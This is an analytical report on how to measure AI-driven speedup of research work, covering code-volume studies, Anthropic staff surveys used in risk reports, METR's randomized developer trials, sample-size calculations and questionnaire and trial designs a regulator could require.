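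Kwa still believes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. He adds that AI helps with other work too, and that speeding up that work by a factor of 1.3 would raise the 2.83 figure to 3.22. Outsiders can't settle the argument because only Anthropic has the data on wordiness, discarded code and working time. But anyone who accepts the eightfold increase in code and thinks uplift is below 2 has to believe either that much of the new code is padding or that coding was a smaller part of the job than Kwa assumes.

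Research also needs computing power, so even an uplift of 2.83 wouldn't make Anthropic's models improve 2.83 times as fast. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. By that rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. So Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the gain from AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

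### Eight times the lines, a fifth more releases

Software developers outside the AI companies have seen similar jumps in how much code they write, and researchers have tracked what happened to that code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks.

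| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

A 741% increase means 8.4 times as many lines, almost the same multiple as Anthropic's, yet these developers published only a fifth more releases. Including autocomplete and agents that work unsupervised, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%.

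Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, such as review. They fitted this model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for the effort that turns it into a product. By their estimates, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% if people there worked no more than before.

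Wordiness can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect counts of pull requests or releases. Splitting work into smaller pieces can't be the whole explanation either, because it would raise the later counts and hide the drop-off, and lines per commit didn't fall after adoption.

The elasticity estimated from the GitHub data, 0.25, is lower than any value Kwa accepts, though it isn't quite the same quantity because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed. With that value, Kwa's formulas would imply that coding had become about 270 times faster and took up 1.5% of researchers' time. The uplift would still be about 2.5, because his model assumes that researchers use the freed hours well. So the elasticity doesn't explain why the two results differ. Kwa assumes that all lines of code are equally valuable and that people make the best use of the time they save, and the GitHub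 data suggest that at least one of these assumptions often fails.

The study doesn't establish that uplift at Anthropic is 1.2. It covers public projects, many of them by occasional contributors, and a published version can contain more than it used to. Anthropic has newer models and uses Claude to check every proposed change, which may ease the review bottleneck. The study also found that agents raised output at later stages by more than autocomplete did, so the drop-off may shrink as tools improve. Still, the results are a good reason to reject any claim that eight times as much code means several times as much finished work.

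### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is speeding up research, new results should eventually arrive faster. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used agents to collect public records of discoveries and checked whether the trend lines became steeper around January 2026.

Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI demonstrably found 18 of those 39. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, although such records lag behind discovery. In mathematics, AI helped solve three problems from long-standing lists, and the number of combinatorics papers posted each month to a major preprint site roughly doubled between January and July. Cunningham and Rush still call the evidence from the problem lists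 weak, because solutions to famous problems are rare.

AI research is closest to their third category, making algorithms more efficient, where they found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series. One series tracks a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI has made five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. The best chess engine, Stockfish, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change.

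These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's internal test, in which Claude's rewrites of a small training program made it 52 times faster, compared with 3 times faster a year earlier. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and the code behind public records has usually been tuned for years already. AI companies may also be keeping their best efficiency discoveries to themselves, which METR considers plausible, so the flat trends are weak evidence about what happens inside Anthropic. The trends also rest on data gathered by agents, which Cunningham and Rush expect still contains some mistakes.

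### What a bottleneck-weighted figure would need

A company could report how much faster the whole research process has become, instead of how much more code it produces. It would need to list the stages of the work, including review and waiting for training runs, record how much of people's time each stage took before AI and takes now, and estimate how many times faster each stage has become. Experiments that run correctly, or changes still in use a month later, would be better units for this than lines of code.

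The company could then calculate uplift from either the old or the new mix of work. With the old mix, it would divide each stage's old fraction of time by its speed-up, add up the results and divide 1 by the total. This figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has sped up. With the new mix, it would multiply each stage's new fraction of time by its speed-up and add up the results. This figure is too high because it values extra work at the time it would have taken by hand, as with the four years of error fixes.

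In Kwa's example with σ = 1, coding takes up half of working time both before and after it becomes eight times faster. The uplift is 1.78 using the old mix of work, the same as Amdahl's law gives, and 4.5 using the new mix. Kwa's 2.83 lies between them. Publishing both the 1.78 and the 4.5 would show readers how much the answer depends on treating the extra code as valuable, without requiring them to accept a particular σ.

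Knowing how researchers divide their time now would be useful by itself. If Anthropic's researchers still spend about as much time coding as they did in 2024, Kwa's formulas imply a σ near 1. A sharp fall in coding time would mean that other work is holding them back. A company could also ask a model to remove redundant lines from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does, and use the difference to correct for wordiness.

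A company could still inflate its uplift by leaving out a slow stage. In the filter project, leaving out the four weeks spent waiting for training runs would raise the uplift from 1.6 to 2. An auditor could catch the omission by comparing the listed stages with the calendar. The speed-ups are harder to check, and at a company where hardly anyone still works without AI, the easiest method is to ask the staff.

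## Staff surveys: asking researchers how much faster AI makes them

Anthropic has surveyed its technical staff about Claude at least four times since August 2025, and the average uplift they report has risen from 1.5 to about 4. Claude got much better over those months, but Anthropic also changed whom it asked, what it asked them and how it averaged the answers, so we can't tell from the four results how much of the rise came from better models.

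### Four surveys at one company

In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers answered the first survey. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work and feeling 50% more productive with it (Anthropic, 2025). They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier.

The main question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" Staff chose from eight answers, the highest of which was getting more than 100% more done in the same time. Someone whose output had grown eightfold had to choose the same answer as someone whose output had slightly more than doubled. About 14% of respondents reported gains above 100%, so the average depends on the value Anthropic assigned to that answer. Counting it as 300% instead of 110% would add 27 percentage points to the average.

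Anthropic recruited 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, to assess Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then estimated their uplift. The median gain was 100% (an uplift of 2) and the mean was 220% (an uplift of 3.2), according to Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests and risks. Nine of the 18 reported gains of at least 100%. The other nine reported less, so the top nine must have averaged more than 340% (an uplift of 4.4).

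The choice of average mattered here. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would count against the model being able to automate entry-level research if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and the median boost was below 3. The median of 2 was below that threshold, but a mean of 3.2 would have been above it.

When Anthropic surveyed 16 people about its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, it deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. The mean estimated speedup fell to 2.5x, although the model was newer, and the median stayed at 2x. Anthropic explained the drop by saying that earlier surveys had focused on "superusers".

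The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners, gives the highest figure of the four. Anthropic asked technical staff about their uplift "relative to zero AI assistance" in what METR describes as a 130-person poll on Slack, a workplace chat service. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, and it gives very high answers less weight than the ordinary mean does. For example, the answers 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 5.1 and a geometric mean of 3.9.

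| Model | Who answered | Method | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Eight answer boxes | Mean 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Estimate after two hours of testing | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Estimate of own uplift | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 | Slack poll, compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4 |

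### Four times what?

After the Mythos figure came out, Redwood Research objected that Anthropic hadn't defined productivity. Its post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, lists several things that "four times as productive" could mean:

- AI is as useful as having everyone at the company think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, without any AI.
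- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff with the same skills, without any AI.
- Repeating last week's work without AI would take four weeks.
- AI does a certain fraction of the work, perhaps three quarters.

Making researchers four times faster is worth much more than having four times as many of them, because extra people can't help much when each step of a project depends on the last. Repeating last week's work is an even weaker test, since much of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it easy.

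Redwood worked out what the first meaning would imply. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, which raises labor to the power 0.55, an uplift of 4 would make algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes only two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would go about 1.75 times as fast:

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

That is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic acceleration. Redwood thought this was very unlikely to be happening, and said that if it were, its median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. Redwood guessed that the uplift was 1.55, which by the same formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

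Anthropic also denied that progress had doubled, but for a different reason. It accepted the fourfold figure as "consistent with our own internal experience of the model" but argued that research also depends on computing power. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. Under Redwood's formula, an uplift of 5.3 would be enough. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and even with 0.3 the required uplift is only 21. The exponent would have to be about 0.25 for the required uplift to be 40.

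Redwood's constants are guesses, so Anthropic may have better ones. But the gap could also mean that staff were giving a general impression of how useful Mythos was, in which case the survey's 4 shouldn't be used in any formula. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long people spent answering it and whether the company took the result seriously. Without those details, it's hard to say who is right.

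### Why speed overstates value

METR tried to write a better question when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 people who had founded companies or managed staff. One question was about speed, and three were about what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. For example, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

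The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, and the median answer for speed was 3. METR had expected a bigger gap, because when work takes less time, people take on tasks they would otherwise skip.

Suppose a researcher on the filter project spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week working as she always has. In the other four hours she has an agent build an interactive dashboard of the team's results, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours, so her speed-up is 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9. METR uses similar arithmetic for an academic who builds a small website. But if her team would have given up only six hours of her ordinary work for the dashboard, she delivered 42 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, an uplift of 1.05.

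Her answer of 3.9 is accurate, since the dashboard would have taken her 120 hours without AI, but she would never have spent that time on it. Anthropic's staff said in August 2025 that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened without Claude. Since Claude was involved in 59% of their work, that is about 16% of everything they did. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks would take with and without AI. That comparison would include all of this extra work.

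Estimates based on records instead of memory can also overstate the speedup. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used the Claude Code sessions of seven METR staff to estimate how much time AI had saved them. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, but the analysis covers only tasks that staff had chosen to give to an agent, and its author believed their true uplift was substantially lower.

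There are also reasons to doubt METR's value figures. METR looked closely at the seven people who answered 10 or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew developers in METR's early-2025 trial had overestimated their speed, though METR points out that they may also have overcorrected or done different work.

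The sample isn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, 37% of respondents were academics or PhD students, and many of the others came through METR's own networks. So 1.4 to 2 is a poor estimate for Anthropic's researchers, who have better models. The difference between 2 and 3 is more informative, because both answers came from the same group of people.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. The question helps check whether people believe their own estimates, but METR considers the answers weak evidence because some people offered more than their whole estimated pay and because employers, rather than staff, receive most of the value.

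### How "none of the participants" came about

Anthropic also used surveys of uplift in its safety case. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on answers from the same 16 people. They judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

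Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as very low estimates of their own uplift. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

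The episode comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR concluded that the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It listed several faults in the design:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.
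- Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a stricter tier of safeguards. A table heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have nudged people towards a low answer.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied high risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
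- There were only 16 respondents, and METR doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had barely used.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. It objected that the survey couldn't support that conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

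Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos but did not follow up with them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on tooling. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents. Comparing them with the "none" for Opus 4.6 would therefore exaggerate the change between models, since only the Opus 4.6 survey included follow-up conversations.

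### How to get the answer you want

Imagine a company with 100 researchers. Twenty use AI all day and honestly report an uplift of 4x. The other 80 use it less and honestly report 1.5x, so the average is 2x. If the company surveys only the heavy users, it gets 4x. If it posts a poll in a chat channel, and 60% of the heavy users but only 15% of the others reply, it gets 2.75x. It could get a low figure by surveying the 80 in the week a new model arrives, before they have learned to use it. Anthropic acknowledges that it faces a dilemma in choosing whom to survey, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who hardly use a model can't judge it well.

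Answers also depend on which tasks staff have in mind. The August 2025 questionnaire asked about "tasks where you currently use Claude", which leaves out the tasks Claude was no good at and so raises the estimate. A question about the hardest problem of the month would lower it. Staff can also overestimate recent successes. In the first weeks of using Mythos, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. It noted that it had checked only the positive claims.

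The first question in the August 2025 survey was the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledged that staff who weren't anonymous might have inflated their answers. Being named could also lead people to give lower answers, if they worry about telling their employer that a model does most of their job.

Staff who own shares have the same interest in a high figure as their company, while staff who want to launch a model soon may prefer a figure low enough to avoid triggering stricter safeguards. Suppose a survey of 18 people triggers those safeguards at a median of 3, and ten people honestly answer 3.2 while eight answer 2. The median is 3.2. If two of the ten answer 2.5 instead, the median drops to 2.5 and the safeguards aren't triggered. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's staff did anything like this, but it is easy to do in a small survey with an announced threshold.

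### A questionnaire that a regulator could require

A regulator could set the wording so that every frontier developer asked the same questions. The value questions below are based on METR's. A note at the top would define "AI tools" as any product built on a language model, including autocomplete, and would not mention thresholds or expected results.

1. Check your calendar for last month. Which three pieces of work took the most time, and how many hours did each take?
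2. Without AI tools, how many months would you have needed to deliver work that your team would find equally valuable?
3. Without AI tools, how many months would you have needed to do exactly the same work?
4. What percentage of your hours went on work that nobody would have done without AI tools?
5. How did you divide your hours between choosing and designing experiments, writing code, waiting for runs, checking AI output, analysing results and everything else?
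6. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the best model you have used at work could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher on your team within three months, given modest new tooling?
7. How many hours have you spent using that model?
8. Has anyone at the company discussed with you how to answer this survey?

People could give any number for questions 2 and 3, or say that they can't judge. Being able to say so matters more each year, as companies hire people who have never done the job without AI. Team managers would answer question 2 for their whole team, since METR expects managers to give less biased answers than individual researchers. Redwood would survey mainly employees who have thought hard about what uplift means. A company could brief a separate panel of those employees and ask them the same questions, as long as it didn't mix their results with the main sample's.

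An outside administrator would use the full staff list to choose people at random from every research team, with more from larger teams. Suppose answers typically differ from the average by a factor of two either way. If the true uplift is 2, a random sample of 16 people could easily give an estimate anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8, while a sample of 200 would narrow that range to about 1.8 to 2.2. At 20 minutes each, 200 people would spend 67 hours on a round, less than two weeks of one person's time. A bigger sample wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff share, such as overestimating how much time AI saves.

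The administrator would keep the names so that the same people could take part in later rounds, and would give the company only grouped answers so that staff could speak freely. If some answers needed clarifying, it would contact a random selection of respondents rather than only those with high answers, and publish the results from before and after the clarifications. It would also publish the median, the geometric mean and each team's response rate.

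The company would run the survey every March and September, regardless of its model releases, so that it couldn't pick a flattering month. Each round could also ask respondents to forecast their uplift a year later. METR's respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. Asking the same people again then would show whether their estimate matched their forecast.

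## Randomized trials: comparing work with and without AI

People who answer a survey about uplift have to imagine working without AI. In a randomized trial, participants actually do some of the work without it. Researchers randomly choose which tasks or people get AI, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to AI.

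### METR's 2025 trial

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR allowed it on 136 tasks and forbade it on 110. The tasks took two hours on average. When METR allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

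Because the programmers defined the tasks before randomization, they couldn't look more productive by writing more code or by splitting one job into three. They wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, so a trial that counted lines would have shown a productivity gain.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at estimating how long a task would take, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

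Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, and the projects were old and averaged over a million lines. The AI was also unreliable (programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Cheating was an unlikely cause because it appeared in only 3 of 54 recordings. The sample was small, with 16 programmers, and Becker and colleagues warned that the same tools could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

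The 19% is now history. It describes models from early 2025, and METR's own later data point the other way.

### The follow-up that METR doesn't trust

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026. The last column of this table converts the change in time to uplift.

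| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. People still posted that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected them by pointing out that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

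The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

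A trial can understate the uplift from AI if it leaves out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI makes 60 of them 1.2 times as fast and the other 40 five times as fast. All the work takes 1,000 hours without AI and 580 with it, so the uplift is 1.72. If the team leaves out those 40 tasks, even a perfectly run trial on the rest will give an uplift of 1.2.

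Many programmers had also started running agents in the background while they worked on something else, which makes hours hard to record. If someone spends half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work, and two hours on another job while it runs, the task could be recorded as taking half an hour or two and a half hours. If the task would have taken three hours by hand, the uplift is a factor of 6 or 1.2.

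METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed. METR thinks the main cause was the programmers' higher expectations of AI, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by the blogger TFD, tries to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. In the whole sample, AI cut time by 6%. On tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, it cut time by 12%, compared with 5% on the others. The programmer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the work was missing and that it resembled the high end of the sample, and got a saving of about 20%. This is a rough exercise, as TFD says, because the submitted tasks can't show how fast AI would have been on the missing ones. If AI does some of the missing tasks ten times as fast, 20% is much too low.

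METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That's reasonable for time saved but less clear for value, because some of the missing tasks may be like the dashboard in the previous section. Leaving those out might bring the estimate closer to the value of the AI's work.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) interprets the new data as a sign that recent models speed programmers up materially, but it also calls the trial method "now unreliable". Both can be true, because data biased in a known direction still provide some information, though in this case not the size of the speedup.

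### Trials inside Google and Microsoft

Some of the companies that build AI tools have run randomized trials on their own staff. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which researchers at Microsoft and GitHub asked outside programmers to write a small web server. Those with the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. A web server is a textbook exercise, and AI models' training data includes many examples.

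*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google trial meant to be more realistic. In the summer of 2024, the researchers trained 96 of the company's engineers on three AI features, then randomly assigned half of them to work with the features switched off. Every engineer had the same task, which was to add a message-logging service to an existing change of ten files and 474 lines. Software timed them until all the tests passed.

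The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, an uplift of 1.27. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that AI had no effect. The team was testing its own company's tools and acknowledges this as a risk.

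Microsoft ran a longer trial on ordinary work, offering Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. In 2023 the consulting firm Accenture ran a similar trial with 320 developers, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers to use Copilot in a random order, some teams six weeks before others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the three trials and found that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 46%.

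That range is wide for a study of 4,867 people, partly because developers merge nothing in many weeks, which makes the counts noisy, and partly because few people took up the offer at first. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who could have Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after reminder emails the following February. By April 2023 the control group was asking for access, and Microsoft ended the trial early. MIT Sloan reported that Mert Demirer stressed that the companies had designed and run the experiments, while he and his fellow economists analysed the data.

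*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports another trial at Microsoft, which gave one group Copilot for three weeks and also tracked how developers' beliefs about AI changed.

These trials all covered software engineering rather than AI research, and the tools they tested are now two to four years old. They do show that a large AI developer can withhold a tool at random, for an afternoon or for several months, and still release its products.

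*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), Microsoft's most recent study, was not randomized. It followed tens of thousands of engineers after the company began offering two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than was forecast from engineers who used neither agent. But adoption was voluntary, and teams expecting a busy spring might have been keener to try an agent. A check with a fake start date in October 2025 found no difference between the groups, which supports the result but can't rule out the effect of something else that changed in January. Microsoft gave Claude Code to some divisions before others anyway, so it could have randomized the order with little extra effort and removed most of the doubt.

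### How many tasks a trial needs

Task times vary a lot, so a trial needs enough tasks for the effect of AI to stand out. Times tend to vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and researchers therefore work with the logarithm of the time. The number of tasks needed in each arm (with AI and without) is then roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ (ln u)²

Here u is the uplift the trial should be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation of log time. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If σ is 0.9, a task can easily take 2.5 times as long as a typical one, or 40% as long, and the numerator is 2 × 7.84 × 0.81 = 12.7.

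For an uplift of 1.5, ln u is 0.405 and its square is 0.164, so n is 12.7 ÷ 0.164, or about 77. For an uplift of 1.1, the square is 0.0091, so n is about 1,400.

| Uplift to detect | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,400 |
| 1.25 | 255 |
| 1.5 | 77 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 7 |

The standard deviation of 0.9 is a guess, and may be too high. In Google's trial it was 0.69, which would reduce the tasks needed per arm to about 45 to detect an uplift of 1.5 and about 820 to detect 1.1. But Google's engineers all did the same task, and a mixture of research tasks should vary more. Forecasts of how long each task will take, like those in METR's trial, reduce the number of tasks needed. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the actual times (both in logs), adjusting for them removes 36% of the variance and cuts the number of tasks needed by the same share. Google's trial had 48 people per arm,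 enough to detect an uplift of about 1.5 reliably. It estimated an uplift of 1.27, so an inconclusive result was likely.

The formula assumes that each task is randomized separately. If a company randomizes people instead, it needs more tasks, because one person's tasks resemble each other. With 10 tasks per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many. Detecting an uplift of 1.5 would then take about 22 people per arm, which is easy, but detecting an uplift of 1.1 would take about 390.

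The bottom row of the table is the most useful for judging claims of large uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from Mythos at about 4. If that held for ordinary tasks, a trial with 7 tasks per arm would probably detect it. The formula is unreliable for tiny samples, so 30 per arm would be more sensible, but that is still only a couple of weeks' work for a small team. Large trials are necessary only when the uplift is small.

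### Could a law require a trial?

A law could require a company to run a trial, but getting a useful result would be harder. The biggest obstacle is that people avoid working without AI, which spoiled METR's follow-up. Employees can't decline as easily as volunteers, but they can postpone the tasks they'd hate to do by hand or secretly use a model on their phone. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Keeping trials short also matters because two months without AI, unlike two days, could lead a good researcher to look for another job.

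The company could also record the tasks that people hold back from the trial, with their forecasts of how much time AI would save on each, and publish how many there were. Readers could then see whether a reported uplift of 1.2 covers 95% of the work or half of it. TFD's reanalysis suggests that such forecasts are somewhat informative, since AI saved more time on the tasks where people expected it to save more.

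A control group is hard to isolate when its members work with people who use AI. Someone working without AI still reviews code that agents wrote, uses tools that colleagues built with AI, and gets advice that came from a model. This speeds up the control group, so the measured uplift is too small. It can also be too large, if people with AI fill the review queue and everyone else has to wait. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers' odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it. Some of this difference arises because similar people tend to work together, but people assigned to work without AI are still likely to start using it if many of their colleagues do. Randomizing whole teams, as Microsoft did with 1,130 of its developers in 2022, helps, but a frontier developer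 may have too few research teams for that to work well.

Tests of large uplifts are affordable. The pay for METR's 246 two-hour tasks comes to about $74,000. Suppose a frontier developer used tasks that take a week with AI, and the uplift was 1.5. Each of the 77 tasks done without AI would take an extra half week, or about 39 extra weeks in total. But to detect an uplift of 1.1, the company would need 2,800 week-long tasks, enough to occupy 100 researchers for more than six months.

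The result of a six-month trial would be out of date by the time it finished. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a trial of that length would average over several models and not measure the effect of any one of them. In June 2025, Cui and colleagues were still analysing autocomplete from 2022 and 2023, while METR's programmers had already moved on to agents. A law would need to require small trials that finish within weeks, even though these can detect only large effects.

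A company can influence the result most through its choice of tasks. AI coding tools made people 55.8% faster at writing a small web server in one trial and 19% slower on projects they knew well in another, although the tools and people also differed. A company could pick short, well-defined coding jobs to get a high figure, or its messiest code to get a low one. To prevent this, an auditor could draw tasks at random from everything that research teams plan to do in the next month, before each task is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

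Even when tasks are drawn at random, a trial favors work with a clear end. In the filter project, a trial could measure how long it took to write the filter, but it couldn't easily measure the decision to give the filter machine time ahead of twenty other ideas, because someone might decide in a minute and be wrong.

A law would also have to specify what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using about five. Effects were positive more often when people reported their impressions than when researchers measured outcomes directly. If every company chose its own five measures, the results would be impossible to compare. The best candidate is the time taken to finish a predefined task, because padding the code doesn't improve that figure.

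Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such trials as "moderate". They would also test AI working alone, which takes little extra work once the company has results from people and shows whether the humans still add anything. But they warn that results are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill, and they don't include trials among the metrics they suggest governments collect confidentially. It seems reasonable to require a one-off trial to test a striking claim. A quarterly trial that forbids AI would probably become a formality, with staff submitting the tasks they don't mind doing slowly.

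### Cheaper designs

When a company has a new internal model, it could randomly choose which teams get it first and have the others keep the old model for six weeks. Nobody has to work without AI, so people have much less reason to refuse or to hide tasks. The electronics manufacturer did this with Copilot, though the gap between teams was too short for the results to be precise by themselves. If 50 people got the model early and 50 waited, and each finished five tasks a week, the comparison could detect a gain of about 1.27 under the assumptions above. Measuring everyone's speed beforehand would make the estimate more precise.

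Staggered access measures how much better the new model is than the old one, not the uplift from AI as a whole. Multiplying the gains from successive models to estimate that total also compounds their errors. Four successive gains of 15% multiply to 1.75, but if each estimate is 5% too high, the total is 22% too high. Comparing successive models is still useful, because hardly anyone does it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it, rather than a newer model with an older one. For a regulator worried about models speeding up the development of their successors, the gain from one model to the next is close to the right measure.

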